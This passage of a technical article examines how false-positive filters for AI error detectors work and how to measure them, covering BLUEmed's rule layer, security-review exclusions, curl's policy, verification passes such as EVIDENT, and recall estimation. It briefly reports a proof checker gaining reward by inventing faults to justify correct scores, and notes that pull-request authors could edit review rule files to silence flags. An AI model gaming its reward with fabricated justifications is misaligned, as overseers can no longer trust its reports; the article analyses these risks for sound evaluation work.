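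PALLA also had compiler feedback, which immediately shows whether a program is valid and often why it isn't. Error detection usually lacks such feedback. Someone has to work out by hand why a flag on a clinical note is false, and two people may attribute the same flag to different causes.

### The rules in BLUEmed

BLUEmed, the debate checker for clinical notes, ends with a "safety layer" of hand-written rules. The system is meant to find substituted terms, such as "atrial flutter" in a note that should say "atrial fibrillation". You and colleagues based the rules on false positives they had noticed during development, and the rules run in a fixed order after the judge's verdict:

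| Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two-term rule | Neither expert names both a wrong term and a replacement | Withdraws the flag |
| Consensus override | Both experts flag the note, and each names a wrong term and a replacement | Keeps the flag, or restores it if the judge passed the note |
| Five domain rules | The note is still flagged, there is no valid pair of terms, and one of five patterns appears | Withdraws the flag |
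| Confidence check | Neither expert gave a confidence score | Withdraws the flag |

The two-term rule is sensible because it makes the experts commit to a checkable claim. But it tests only whether they supply a pair of terms. An expert who wants to replace "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" passes, even though both mean the same thing. In their survey of earlier work, You and colleagues mention withdrawing flags when the two terms are synonyms, but their description of the layer doesn't include this step. It also doesn't require the "wrong" term to appear in the note, which a program could easily check.

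A program extracts the pairs by matching patterns in the experts' text, so the rule can also remove a correct flag because of its format. This may have lowered recall for the smaller models. With Llama 3.2 3B and no worked examples, BLUEmed's recall was 7%, and You et al. say that small models often fail to produce the structured output the system needs. The published scores don't show how many of Llama's correct flags the rule removed.

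The rest of the layer removes flags, but the consensus override restores a flag when both experts flag a note and the judge passes it. The layer can therefore raise recall as well as lower it. You et al. justify the override by calling agreement on both the error and its correction the most reliable signal in the system. But their condition requires only that each expert supply a valid pair, so two experts who object to entirely different words would meet it. The experts were also two instances of the same model, so they could share a misconception despite reading different references.

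The five domain rules withdraw a flag for the following reasons:

- A culture or laboratory result in the note confirms the diagnosis.
- Several phrases such as "should have ordered" or "failed to confirm" suggest a gap in procedure.
- The discussion is about adverse reactions or drug interactions.
- The experts call one term "more specific" or a "broader term", which makes the two terms variants of each other.
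- The experts use three or more expressions of uncertainty between them.

As described, none of these rules can ever withdraw a flag. Each one requires a note that is still flagged and has no valid pair of terms. The two-term rule has already withdrawn every flag of that kind, and the override restores a flag only when both experts have supplied pairs. The possible cases are:

| Judge's verdict | What the experts supplied | When the domain rules run |
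|---|---|---|
| Flag | No valid pair | The flag is already gone |
| Flag | At least one valid pair | The pair blocks the domain rules |
| Pass | Both flag the note and both give valid pairs | The flag is back, but the pairs block the domain rules |
| Pass | Anything else | There is no flag to withdraw |

The program may behave differently from its description. If the domain rules use a stricter test for a valid pair than the two-term rule does, some flags could still reach them. Counting how often each rule fires on the test notes would show whether this happens.

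Changing the order would not help. If the domain rules ran first, they would withdraw only flags that the two-term rule would withdraw anyway. They would have an effect only if they applied to flags that do come with a pair of terms, and there they could withdraw many correct flags. Of the 311 errors in the test notes, 97 are management errors, and "should have ordered" is a natural way to describe one. Another 36 concern drug treatment. The experts have to explain each error's clinical consequences, which for a wrong drug will often be adverse reactions.

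The uncertainty rule has a fixed limit of three phrases, so it becomes more likely to drop a flag after a second round of debate just because there is more text. Medical writing is also full of words like "may" and "possible", whether or not the writer has doubts.

The final check withdraws a flag if both experts left out their scores, but keeps a flag if one of them gave even the lowest possible score. It therefore has little to do with confidence, despite its name.

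You and colleagues did not test the safety layer on its own, though doing so would take almost no extra work because the judge's verdict already exists when the layer starts. Comparing that verdict with the final one on each of the 597 notes would give the layer's retention and pass-through, and the number of flags it restored.

### Excluding whole categories

Other filters don't examine the individual flag and instead withdraw everything of a certain type. Anthropic publishes an open-source security reviewer that reads each pull request and posts comments on it. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* announces that the reviewer applies customisable rules against false positives and known issues. By default it leaves out these categories:

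- denial of service, where an attacker makes a service unavailable
- missing rate limits, which let someone send unlimited requests
- exhaustion of memory or processor time
- missing input validation without a proven impact
- open redirects, where a link to a trusted site forwards the visitor to another one

A team can add its own instructions in a text file.

Similar lists existed before language models reviewed code. In 2024, HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report vulnerabilities to companies, already excluded most reports about rate limiting. It excludes clickjacking (tricking someone into clicking a hidden button) only on pages without sensitive actions, and permissive settings for sharing data between websites only if the reporter hasn't shown that they affect security.

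Categories like rate limiting probably produce false alarms because most functions have no rate limit of their own, so a detector can almost always report one as missing. A detector that reads only one function can't check whether a server in front of it already limits requests.

A category rule is cheap to run and easy to explain, but it withdraws the real errors in the category along with the false alarms. Take the 100 true and 400 false flags from before, and suppose that 120 of them concern rate limiting, of which 6 are true. Suppose also that 20 of the 120 concern login pages, and that these include 5 of the 6 true flags. A team could exclude the whole category, or exclude it everywhere except on login pages:

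| Rule | True flags left | False flags left | Precision | Retention | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 400 | 20.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Exclude all rate-limiting flags | 94 | 286 | 24.7% | 94% | 71.5% |
| Exclude them except on login pages | 99 | 301 | 24.8% | 99% | 75.3% |

The two rules have practically the same precision, so a team that looks only at precision would have no reason to prefer the narrower one. The narrower rule keeps five more real errors, but also 15 more false alarms.

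Only 5% of the flags in the category are true. If the errors are ordinary bugs, the threshold under the cost rule is 21%, so excluding the whole category is still better than showing all of it. If they are severe, the threshold is 2.5%, so the team should show the whole category. Whether to exclude a category therefore depends on how much harm its real errors would do, which differs between projects. A missing rate limit is trivial on a private test server, but on a login page it lets an attacker try millions of passwords.

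Anthropic treats some of these categories differently in a newer product, a service that scans whole codebases. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists the service's finding types, which include open redirects and a form of denial of service in which crafted text makes a search pattern run for an extremely long time. The service rates each finding by how exploitable it is in the particular codebase, so the same type of flaw can be severe in one project and minor in another. The older tool has a different job, commenting on small changes, but the contrast suggests that its list is a choice about what to show in a pull request, and that other teams shouldn't copy it as a list of harmless flaws.

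### A written policy as a filter

A project can be more precise about what it doesn't want to hear. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, publishes a disclosure policy with 19 kinds of issue that it does not consider vulnerabilities. The list was written for people who report flaws, but a language model can read it too. Most entries give a reason, and many have exceptions:

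| Issue | Why it doesn't count | When it may count after all |
|---|---|---|
| Small memory leak | Long-running applications already have to cope with growing memory use | The leak is large, or the leaked memory holds sensitive data |
| Transfer that never ends | Transfers can stall for harmless reasons, so applications need safeguards anyway | The flaw gets around the usual safeguards |
| Crash caused by a malicious server | Such a server can already do similar harm by stalling or sending huge amounts of data | Special circumstances make it worse |
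| Misuse of curl's programming interface | curl guarantees security only for documented uses | The documentation is open to another reading |

A plain category rule lacks these exceptions. A filter that excludes all denial of service and memory exhaustion would remove a flag on a large memory leak, which curl may accept as a vulnerability because it can cause denial of service.

Two cases show how much a policy like this could remove. Anthropic's model Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) explains that he and the rest of curl's security team spent several hours on them and confirmed only one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The entry on misuse of the interface would probably have covered those three. Withdrawing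 them would have raised precision from 20% to 50%, although five flags are far too few to estimate a rate.

Stenberg also describes a batch of 45 reports. His team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be just bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any real bug does. Most of the false alarms accurately described a bug but mislabeled it as a vulnerability.

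A filter should move flags like these to the ordinary bug list rather than delete them, so that they no longer take up the security team's time but somebody can still fix them. An AI scanner has done this with curl's code. It found a function that calls itself without limit and crashed it with a 150,000-line configuration file. It filed the crash as a quality problem because an attacker would first have to get the user to run curl with that file, and the policy excludes such attacks. If the policy had excluded all 36 bugs in Stenberg's batch, moving them would have left nine security reports, five of them real.

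Some review tools read instructions of this kind from a specific file. Teams using Anthropic's managed code review service can adjust what Claude flags with a CLAUDE.md or REVIEW.md file in the repository. Teams using AWS's Security Agent can describe the codebase and exclude files or folders from the analysis in a filtering.md file.

Rule files save work, but they make the filter harder to measure. When a rule withdraws a flag after detection, a team can record the flag and later check whether it was true. When the detector is given the policy beforehand, it may never raise the flag, and an excluded folder produces no flags. The team can then find the missing flags only by running the detector on the same code with and without the file. Rule files also create a security problem if the author of a pull request can edit the file in the same change, because the author could switch off the flags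 on their own code. Using the main branch's version of the file would prevent that.

A single false alarm can also lead to a policy. In Claude Security, each project has a *threat model*, a description of how the code runs, who can reach it and which risks the team accepts. Claude writes the first version from the code, which can't show everything about how a company uses it. When a finding describes an attack that is impossible in practice, the user can explain why and ask Claude to update the threat model. One correction may prevent many similar flags, but a wrong or overly broad explanation may also hide real errors of the same kind.

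Dismissing a finding affects only that finding, but the effect lasts. According to Anthropic, a dismissed finding does not reappear in later scans, whereas one marked as fixed reopens if Claude finds the problem again. A correct dismissal can later become wrong, for example if an internal service becomes public. Teams could give each dismissal an expiry date, or review old dismissals whenever the threat model changes.

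How a policy works as a filter depends on how much judgement its entries need. One entry in curl's policy rules out reports of low or medium severity that affect only versions more than three years old, and a program can apply it once someone has settled the severity. Deciding whether a memory leak is small, or whether the leaked memory could contain a password, takes more than the text of the flag, so a person or a model has to check the flag against the code again.

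## Checking each flag a second time

A verification pass rechecks each flag against the flagged item and sometimes other evidence. Passes differ in how much evidence they require. Some use a fresh model call and keep a flag if the model judges it convincing on a second reading. Others use a judge trained on experts' ratings. Others run a program or a formal analysis, which produces evidence that people can check without trusting a model. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it comes with such evidence, called a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can confirm within a set budget.

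### A second model call on radiology reports

The simplest pass sends a model the item, the flag and usually the detector's explanation, and the model answers "keep" or "withdraw". Kim and colleagues tested this on their 1,000 hospital reports. OpenAI's o3 did the main work, and GPT-4.1 nano, which costs about a hundredth as much per token, cleaned up the text. They compared three pipelines:

- **Single prompt:** o3 reads the original report, looks for errors and rules out false alarms, all in one prompt.
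- **Extraction:** GPT-4.1 nano first removes everything except the findings and the radiologist's conclusions. o3 then does both jobs in one prompt.
- **Extraction and verification:** after the same clean-up, o3 lists possible errors in one call and re-examines them in another.

Two physicians judged every flagged report, and two radiologists settled the final labels.

| Pipeline | True flags | False flags | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
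|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Extraction | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Extraction and verification | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

The pipeline with verification found every error the other two found and raised fewer than half as many false flags as the single prompt. But nobody reviewed the unflagged reports, so recall is unknown, and all three pipelines may have missed the same errors. The study also had too few true errors to detect a modest loss of recall. The precision figures are probably a little low, because the reviewers counted typing errors and anything they couldn't confirm from the images as false alarms.

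The study doesn't isolate the effect of the second check. A filter can't add true flags, so the rise from 13 to 14 must come from the separate detection prompt, which no longer also had to rule out false alarms. Kim and colleagues write that the verification step ran on only 88 candidate errors, which is exactly the number of reports still flagged at the end. If both figures are right, verification withdrew nothing and the new detection prompt accounts for the whole difference. More likely, one figure is wrong, but only the number of flags before verification would settle the question.

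To see which false alarms disappeared, two radiologists sorted 30 from each pipeline:

| Kind of false positive | Single prompt | Extraction | Extraction and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header or patient history compared with the findings | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Statements about different sections or body regions compared | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spelling, abbreviations or formatting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Acceptable wording "corrected" to a preferred term | 12 | 14 | 16 |
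| Contradiction claimed without enough support | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Problem created by the extraction itself | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Extraction removed the false alarms about headers. In one, o3 had reported a contradiction because the header and the text gave different dates for an earlier scan, although both dates were legitimate. Kim and colleagues credit verification with removing false alarms about spelling and about mismatches between sections. One of these supposed mismatches was in a report that called the great vessels in the chest normal and a large vein in the abdomen compressed.

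Those two kinds explain little of the improvement, however. They made up 2 of the 30 sampled false alarms before verification, which scales to about 10 of all 151, while the total fell by 77. Extrapolated from the samples, the number of false alarms about wording and unsupported contradictions fell from about 136 to 72. The last pipeline therefore also avoided roughly half of these harder false alarms, which make up nearly all of those that remain.

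Extraction can also increase the number of false flags. On 300 chest X-ray reports from Open-i, a public collection that was already extensively cleaned, the pipeline without extraction produced 22 false flags, the one with extraction produced 41, and the one with verification produced 17. On 300 reports from another collection, CheXpert, the three pipelines produced 25, 19 and 13, in the same order. Each pipeline found two true errors in each collection, and the differences in precision were not statistically significant.

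The choice of model mattered as much as the extra step. With the smaller o4-mini in place of o3, the full pipeline found 12 errors at 8.1% precision, about the same precision as o3 without separate verification. Because o4-mini handled both detection and verification, either stage could explain the low precision.

Most of the savings are in reviewers' time. Kim and colleagues put a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each flagged report takes a minute to review, model and labour costs come to about $76 per true error with the single prompt and $30 with verification. The remaining false alarms are harder to judge, though, and if each flag from the full pipeline takes two minutes, the cost per true error doubles to $60.

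### A second reading of text labels

A second call can do more when its prompt describes the detector's typical mistakes. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* on a related task, where a positive label corresponds to a flag. They used 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, discussed whether projects were ready to leave a probationary period. GPT-4o decided whether each email used any of six arguments, called *codes*, and gave a short reason for each decision.

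In a test on 120 emails, its F1 ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. On the full collection it did much worse. One author audited 60 positive labels per code and found that between 8% and 53% were invalid. Two kinds of mistake recurred:

- **Misinterpretation:** the email doesn't fit the code's definition. For example, it mentions a mentor but says nothing about the quality of the mentoring.
- **Meta-discussion:** the email debates a criterion without applying it to the project. For example, the writer asks whether a supposed rule is really a rule.

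The second pass covered the four codes with the most invalid labels and used the same version of GPT-4o. The model received the email, the code's definition and the reason given for the label. The prompt described both kinds of mistake and asked for a brief analysis, then a verdict in a fixed format. It told GPT-4o to withdraw a label only if none of the reasons behind it held up. The prompt repeated this instruction in capitals because the model tended to reject a label over one bad reason, and the model sometimes still did. An earlier version with a rigid decision tree worked less well, apparently because the structure interfered with this overall judgement.

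Two codes needed extra instructions. For mentor engagement, the prompt included an instruction to be suspicious when writers say they are mentors without connecting this to the project's status.

The published rates for the 60 audited labels per code imply these counts:

| Code | Valid / invalid before | Valid / invalid after | Precision | Retention | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 28 / 32 | 21 / 5 | 47% → 81% | 75% | 16% |
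| Technical and market fit | 32 / 28 | 30 / 7 | 53% → 81% | 94% | 25% |
| Cultural alignment | 44 / 16 | 41 / 4 | 73% → 91% | 93% | 25% |
| Policy compliance | 48 / 12 | 48 / 5 | 80% → 91% | 100% | 42% |

The second check greatly improved precision for every code, but it also removed a quarter of the valid labels for mentor engagement. The results may overstate the prompt's accuracy, because the researchers identified the two kinds of mistake in the same emails they then used to test it.

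They also estimated the effect on the whole collection, using a new random sample of 150 emails. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor engagement, from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market fit, and by 0.04 to 0.05 for the other two codes. The published figures imply that recall stayed at about 89% for policy compliance and fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 88% for cultural alignment.

For the other two codes, the implied recall rises, which is impossible for a pass that can only withdraw labels. For mentor engagement, it rises from 60% to 72%. Dunivin and colleagues combined precision from the audit with the number of positive labels in the random sample, which for mentor engagement was only seven before the second pass and five after it. In the audit, the pass withdrew 34 of 60 labels and kept 75% of the valid ones. If it keeps the same share in the random sample, recall falls from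 60% to 45% and F1 ends up at about 0.58, barely above its starting value. The second pass clearly made the labels more trustworthy, but it probably improved F1 for rare codes much less than reported.

### Judges trained on critiques

A model can also be trained specifically to judge whether reported faults are real. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs. Their proof checker writes an analysis of a proof's faults and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, training rewarded the checker only for using the right format and matching an expert's score:

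score reward = 1 − |checker's score − expert's score|

If a proof deserved 0, the checker could earn the full reward by giving it 0, even if it invented the fault it used to justify the score.

The remedy was a *meta-verifier*. It reads the problem, the proof and the checker's analysis, then lists what is wrong with the analysis and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A high score means that the reported faults exist and justify the checker's verdict on the proof. Shao and colleagues trained it on analyses that mathematicians had scored by the same standard. They then multiplied its score into the checker's reward:

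reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's score

When the meta-verifier gives an invented fault a score of 0, the whole reward is now 0, even if the checker scored the proof correctly.

After this training, the average quality rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these ratings, and the training had rewarded the checker for getting high ones. Some of the rise may therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates more highly but that are no more accurate. Ratings by mathematicians would show how many invented faults disappeared.

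During training the meta-verifier changes the checker and doesn't withdraw individual flags. Shao and colleagues also used it as a filter, to label new proofs automatically:

1. The checker analyses the same proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis counts only if a majority of these assessments support it.
3. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that enough of the analyses with that score count.
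4. If no analysis reports a fault that holds up, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no rate. They also consider judging a reported fault easier than finding one, which is the main reason to expect a second check to help. But if every analysis misses a fault, the meta-verifier has nothing to assess, and the flawed proof gets full marks.

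*CIVER* (2026) describes a trained judge for code review that measures how a critique's validity score changes when the code is edited. The judge scores the critique on the original program, after a repair of the alleged defect, after unrelated edits, and after edits that preserve the program's behaviour. If the critique is valid, its score should fall after the repair but not after the other edits. A trained network combines the original score and the changes in the score into a probability that the critique is valid.

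The method can expose a critique that has little to do with the code it names, but a drop in score doesn't prove that the code was wrong. Suppose a critique flags a missing null check on a pointer that can never be null. Adding the check makes the claim untrue, so the critique's score may fall just as it would for a real bug. The network can identify this false alarm only from the original score.

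### Running a program

For code, data and calculations, a second pass can test the flag on a specific case where the error should appear. The critic described earlier, which could run code on data tables, worked this way. If the error appears, the result is strong evidence for the flag, provided the test expects the right behaviour. If the model that raised the flag also wrote the test, both may rest on the same misreading of the specification.

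A clean run is much weaker evidence against a flag than a failing run is for it, because one failing case is enough to prove an error but no number of clean runs can rule one out. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in economic theory, warns about numerical checks that use a single random seed, since they may confirm a claim only for that seed. A filter that withdraws every flag that lacks a working demonstration will therefore miss real errors that are hard to trigger.

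### Proving that a reported bug cannot occur

A filter can safely withdraw a warning only if it shows that no possible run of the program triggers the error. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tried to do this with a system called EVIDENT. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared vulnerability detectors.) They tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android device drivers from two conventional static analysers, which inspect code without running it. Of these warnings, 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms.

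Analysing a whole operating-system kernel precisely is impractical, so EVIDENT analyses the small part that matters:

1. A language model writes a *harness*, a short C program that sets up the objects the driver needs and calls the suspect code.
2. The harness must leave every relevant number open, so that it can take any value its data type allows.
3. Automatic checks look for mistakes in the harness that could hide a bug. They test whether the set-up has narrowed the inputs, whether the analysis reaches the suspect operation, and whether it bypasses part of the path in the warning. If a check fails, the model gets the result and tries again.
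4. An analyser called Eva works out which values each variable could take. Eva may include impossible values but shouldn't leave out possible ones. If the error can't occur with any of them, EVIDENT withdraws the warning. In every other case, including a failed analysis, the warning stays.

A bug in an audio driver shows why the second step matters. Before writing to a 16-element array, the driver rejects counts above 16 but not negative ones. It then converts the count from 64 bits to 32. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check but becomes 17 when converted, so the loop writes past the end of the array. An earlier filter based on a language model and a manual review both missed this bug. A model writing a harness could also miss it by assuming that the count lies between 0 and 16. Eva would then correctly find no error in the program it was given, because that program would exclude the values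 that trigger the bug.

Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with two filters in which a language model makes the final decision: Codex and BugLens, an earlier system built for this purpose. All results below use GPT-5.5, and the last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Filter | False alarms withdrawn (of 160) | Real bugs withdrawn (of 40) | Precision afterwards | Retention | Pass-through |
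|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% | 100% | 36% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% | 65% | 21% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% | 55% | 23% |
| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% | 73% | 23% |

Precision was 20% before filtering and about 40% after each of these filters, so precision alone doesn't show how they differ. BugLens also classified more warnings correctly overall, 76.5% against EVIDENT's 71%. But under the invented figures used earlier for an ordinary bug, the 25 extra false alarms BugLens withdrew save about 6 hours of work, while the 14 bugs it lost add about 13 hours. The loss would be far greater for severe bugs. Telling Codex to be careful was worthwhile, since it kept seven more bugs and let through only one more false alarm.

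EVIDENT also kept all 40 known bugs with the other three models. It removed 98 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini. The weaker models more often failed to produce a usable harness, so they left more warnings unresolved, and EVIDENT keeps unresolved warnings by default.

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT analysed 57 false alarms without being able to clear them, and one more remained unresolved. The researchers examined these 58 cases and found several causes, which can overlap:

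- In 22 cases, the code contained the safety check or relationship that ruled out the error, but Eva wasn't precise enough to prove it.
- In 21, the analysis used a simplified stand-in for a called function and lost a limit that the real function imposes.
- In 9, the harness skipped a check that the calling code performs.
- In 4, the model built an object incorrectly. For example, it left out the entry that marks the end of a table.

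Some of the rest came from mismatches between the ways in which the original analyser and Eva represent the same line of code.

Further tests showed which restrictions kept the system from withdrawing reports of real bugs. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and no checks ran on the harness, the system withdrew 116 false alarms but also nine real bugs, eight of them because the chosen range was too narrow. Leaving the inputs open reduced the loss to one bug, and adding the checks prevented that loss too. In another variant, GPT-5.5 received Eva's results and made the final decision itself. It withdrew 98 false alarms, fewer than the full system did, and also withdrew four real bugs. In three of those four cases, it was wrong about how C handles integers.

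EVIDENT's guarantee covers the harness but not the original driver, because the checks look only for certain known mistakes. The researchers also developed those checks on the same 200 warnings, although they used harnesses from a different model. Of the 40 bugs, 39 came from one of the two analysers. Losing none of the 40 is good evidence for this approach, but doesn't prove that it never loses a bug.

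### Choosing between rules and a second check

Fixed rules and verification passes differ most in which flags they can handle and in what a person can inspect afterwards:

| | Which flags it can judge | Cost per flag | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Those that match a written condition | Almost nothing | The condition |
| Second model call | Any flag the model can understand | One model call | The model's explanation, which may not be the real reason for its verdict |
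| Trained judge | Critiques similar to those in its training | One or more model calls, after paying for expert ratings and training | A score and sometimes an explanation |
| EVIDENT | Warnings that name an input, a path through the code and a specific error | About $0.50 and ten minutes | The harness, the results of the checks and Eva's analysis |

EVIDENT's cost is for one attempt, but in the tests each warning went through three, and the majority outcome counted. Ten minutes of computing is worthwhile if it saves a kernel developer an hour, but not if a rule can dismiss the same warning immediately. Running reliable rules first reduces the number of flags that need the slower check. A rule that often dismisses real errors shouldn't go first, because those errors would never reach the later check.

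None of these filters recovers errors the detector missed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had a model with web search recheck 31,980 citations that an automatic check had labelled fabricated or unverifiable. The paper did not recheck citations that had passed the automatic check, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but failed on the new collection.

Second model calls are also the most likely to share the detector's mistakes. A rule that looks up whether a function can return an empty pointer gives the right answer whenever its list is right, regardless of any model's output. A second call to the same model has the same gaps in knowledge. It may also accept the first model's framing of the problem, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls "frame inheritance". In that study, models judged another model's solutions to puzzles that require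 inferring a rule from worked examples. In 89% to 100% of cases where a judge approved a wrong solution, it had accepted the proposed rule and repeated the other model's worked examples without testing the rule on the new puzzle. The study concerned answers, not flags, but a verification pass that reads the detector's explanation runs the same risk. Teams could test for it by running the pass with and without the explanation.

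Using a different model for the second check helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two separate reviews by the same model shared 52% of their finds, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. These figures measure overlap in discoveries, not in false alarms, and Song could not verify the original output behind the same-model reviews. Adding more models also helps less than their number suggests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, nine leading models used as judges make so many of the same errors that together they count for about two independent votes.

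Outside evidence is a better safeguard, but if a model writes the test or harness that produces the evidence, that code needs a check that doesn't depend on the same model.

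## Testing whether a filter can be relied on

A filter needs a test on items that played no part in writing its rules. A team can run one in six steps:

1. Freeze the rules, their order, the prompts and the model version.
2. Draw new items at random from the kind of work the filter is meant for. Don't reuse documents or projects from development, because flags from the same source often share a cause.
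3. Run the detector once and save its flags.
4. Run every rule on every saved flag and record the result, even if another rule has already withdrawn the flag.
5. Mix the kept and withdrawn flags, and have two people label each one true or false without knowing what the filter did.
6. Calculate retention and pass-through for the whole filter, then again with each rule left out in turn.

The third step matters because a language model can raise different flags each time it runs. If the team reruns the detector for every version of the filter, it can't tell whether a change in the results came from the filter or from the detector.

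The last step needs no further labelling. Suppose a code reviewer raises 100 true flags and 400 false ones, and its filter has three rules. One withdraws flags on test files, one withdraws null-pointer warnings about functions that never return a null pointer, and one withdraws flags whose explanation contains hedging words such as "might". The (invented) results are:

| Rules in use | True flags left | False flags left | Retention | Pass-through | Precision |
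|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95 | 160 | 95% | 40% | 37% |
| Without the test-file rule | 96 | 220 | 96% | 55% | 30% |
| Without the null-pointer rule | 95 | 250 | 95% | 62.5% | 28% |
| Without the hedging rule | 99 | 170 | 99% | 42.5% | 37% |

The hedging rule should be tested alongside the other two rules, because they may already withdraw most of the false flags it matches. Suppose it matches 90 false flags and 4 true ones, so it could look useful on its own. If the other two rules already withdraw 80 of the false flags and none of the true ones, leaving out the hedging rule brings back 14 flags, of which 4 (29%) are true. That is above the 21% threshold used earlier for an ordinary bug, so the team should drop the rule.

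Leaving out one rule at a time can also make a useful rule look worthless. If two rules withdraw the same flags, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both might let hundreds of false alarms through. The team should therefore test each rule alone as well. Some rules depend on what earlier rules did, such as the consensus override in BLUEmed's safety layer, which You and colleagues did not test separately. For these rules, the team has to rerun the whole filter for each comparison.

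Once a team changes a rule because of the results, the test items have become development items, and the next test needs new ones.

### Auditing the withdrawn flags

People who see only the flags that survive a filter can measure precision, but they will never notice the real errors the filter removed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) searched 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. GPT-5 listed possible mistakes, and a second GPT-5 call removed those it considered false alarms. The researchers checked 316 surviving flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

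That figure isn't enough to calculate the second call's retention. Suppose the call had withdrawn another 200 flags from the same papers. If 10 of those were real mistakes, retention would be 96%, and if 150 were, it would be 64%. Precision among the surviving flags would be 83% in both cases.

Bianchi and colleagues also inserted 90 mistakes into copies of papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. The other 40% may include both mistakes the first call missed and mistakes the second call removed. Comparing the first call's list with the final one would show which were which.

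When there are too many withdrawn flags to check, a team can check a random sample, but a small sample can easily miss the true flags that the filter withdrew. The three-rule filter above withdraws 245 flags, of which 5 are true. If people check 50 of them, there is a 32% chance that they find no true flags and estimate the filter's retention at 100%.

### What a small test can show

Losing no true flags in a test does not mean that a filter never loses any. If a filter loses a share *p* of true flags, independently of one another, the chance that it keeps all *n* in the test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

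upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A filter that loses none of 40 true flags, as EVIDENT did in its test on driver warnings, may still lose up to 7.2% of true flags in general (a one-sided 95% limit). If it lost one of the 40, the limit would rise to about 11%.

| True flags in the test, none lost | The filter may still lose up to |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

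The limit is too optimistic when flags share a cause. Forty true flags from the same three projects may include only a few independent cases.

Collecting 300 true flags can take a lot of work. The detector in the first example, which found 9 of the 10 wrong documents in every 1,000, would have to read about 33,000 documents. People would then have to label about 3,600 flags, because 11 in 12 would be false. Pass-through is much easier to measure for a detector like this because it produces so many false flags.

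### Estimating recall from unflagged items

Retention covers only errors that the detector flagged. To estimate how many errors it missed, people have to check some of the items it did not flag. Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares ways of estimating recall from samples of the retrieved and unretrieved documents.

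Suppose a detector and its filter flag 88 of 1,000 reports, and 14 of the flags are true. These are the figures from the radiology study, where nobody reviewed the other 912 reports. Suppose also that experts check 200 of those 912, chosen at random, and find one error. The estimate is then:

- missed errors = 912 × 1/200 ≈ 4.6
- recall = 14 / (14 + 4.6) ≈ 75%

Finding 1 error in 200 gives only a very rough estimate of the error rate. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from 0.013% to 2.75%. In 912 reports, that means between 0.1 and 25 missed errors, so recall lies between about 36% and 99%.

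The upper end is impossible because the experts have already found one missed error, so recall can't exceed 14/15, or 93%. Webber found that intervals are too wide if they ignore how much of a small collection people have already checked. He recommends a beta-binomial model, which estimates how many errors remain among the unchecked items. In this example, it gives a range of roughly 42% to 93%.

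If the experts had found no errors, estimated recall would have been 100%, although actual recall could still have been as low as 54%. Even with five missed errors among the 912 reports, a sample of 200 would contain none of them 29% of the time. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own system and report only a single estimate have an incentive to check fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to include one the system missed.

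Recall estimates from small samples also tend to be too high. In one of Webber's examples, true recall was 25%, but estimates based on 100 documents from each group averaged 31%.

A filter creates a third group to sample, the flags it withdraws. These probably contain a larger share of real errors than the items the detector never flagged, so a team should sample them separately. Webber notes that dividing a collection this way makes the estimate more accurate when the groups differ in how many relevant documents they contain.

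### How two benchmarks inserted errors

Because natural errors are rare and hard to find, many researchers insert their own. They then know where each error is and can measure recall or retention without reading every document. But the results depend on how they make the errors and which ones they keep.

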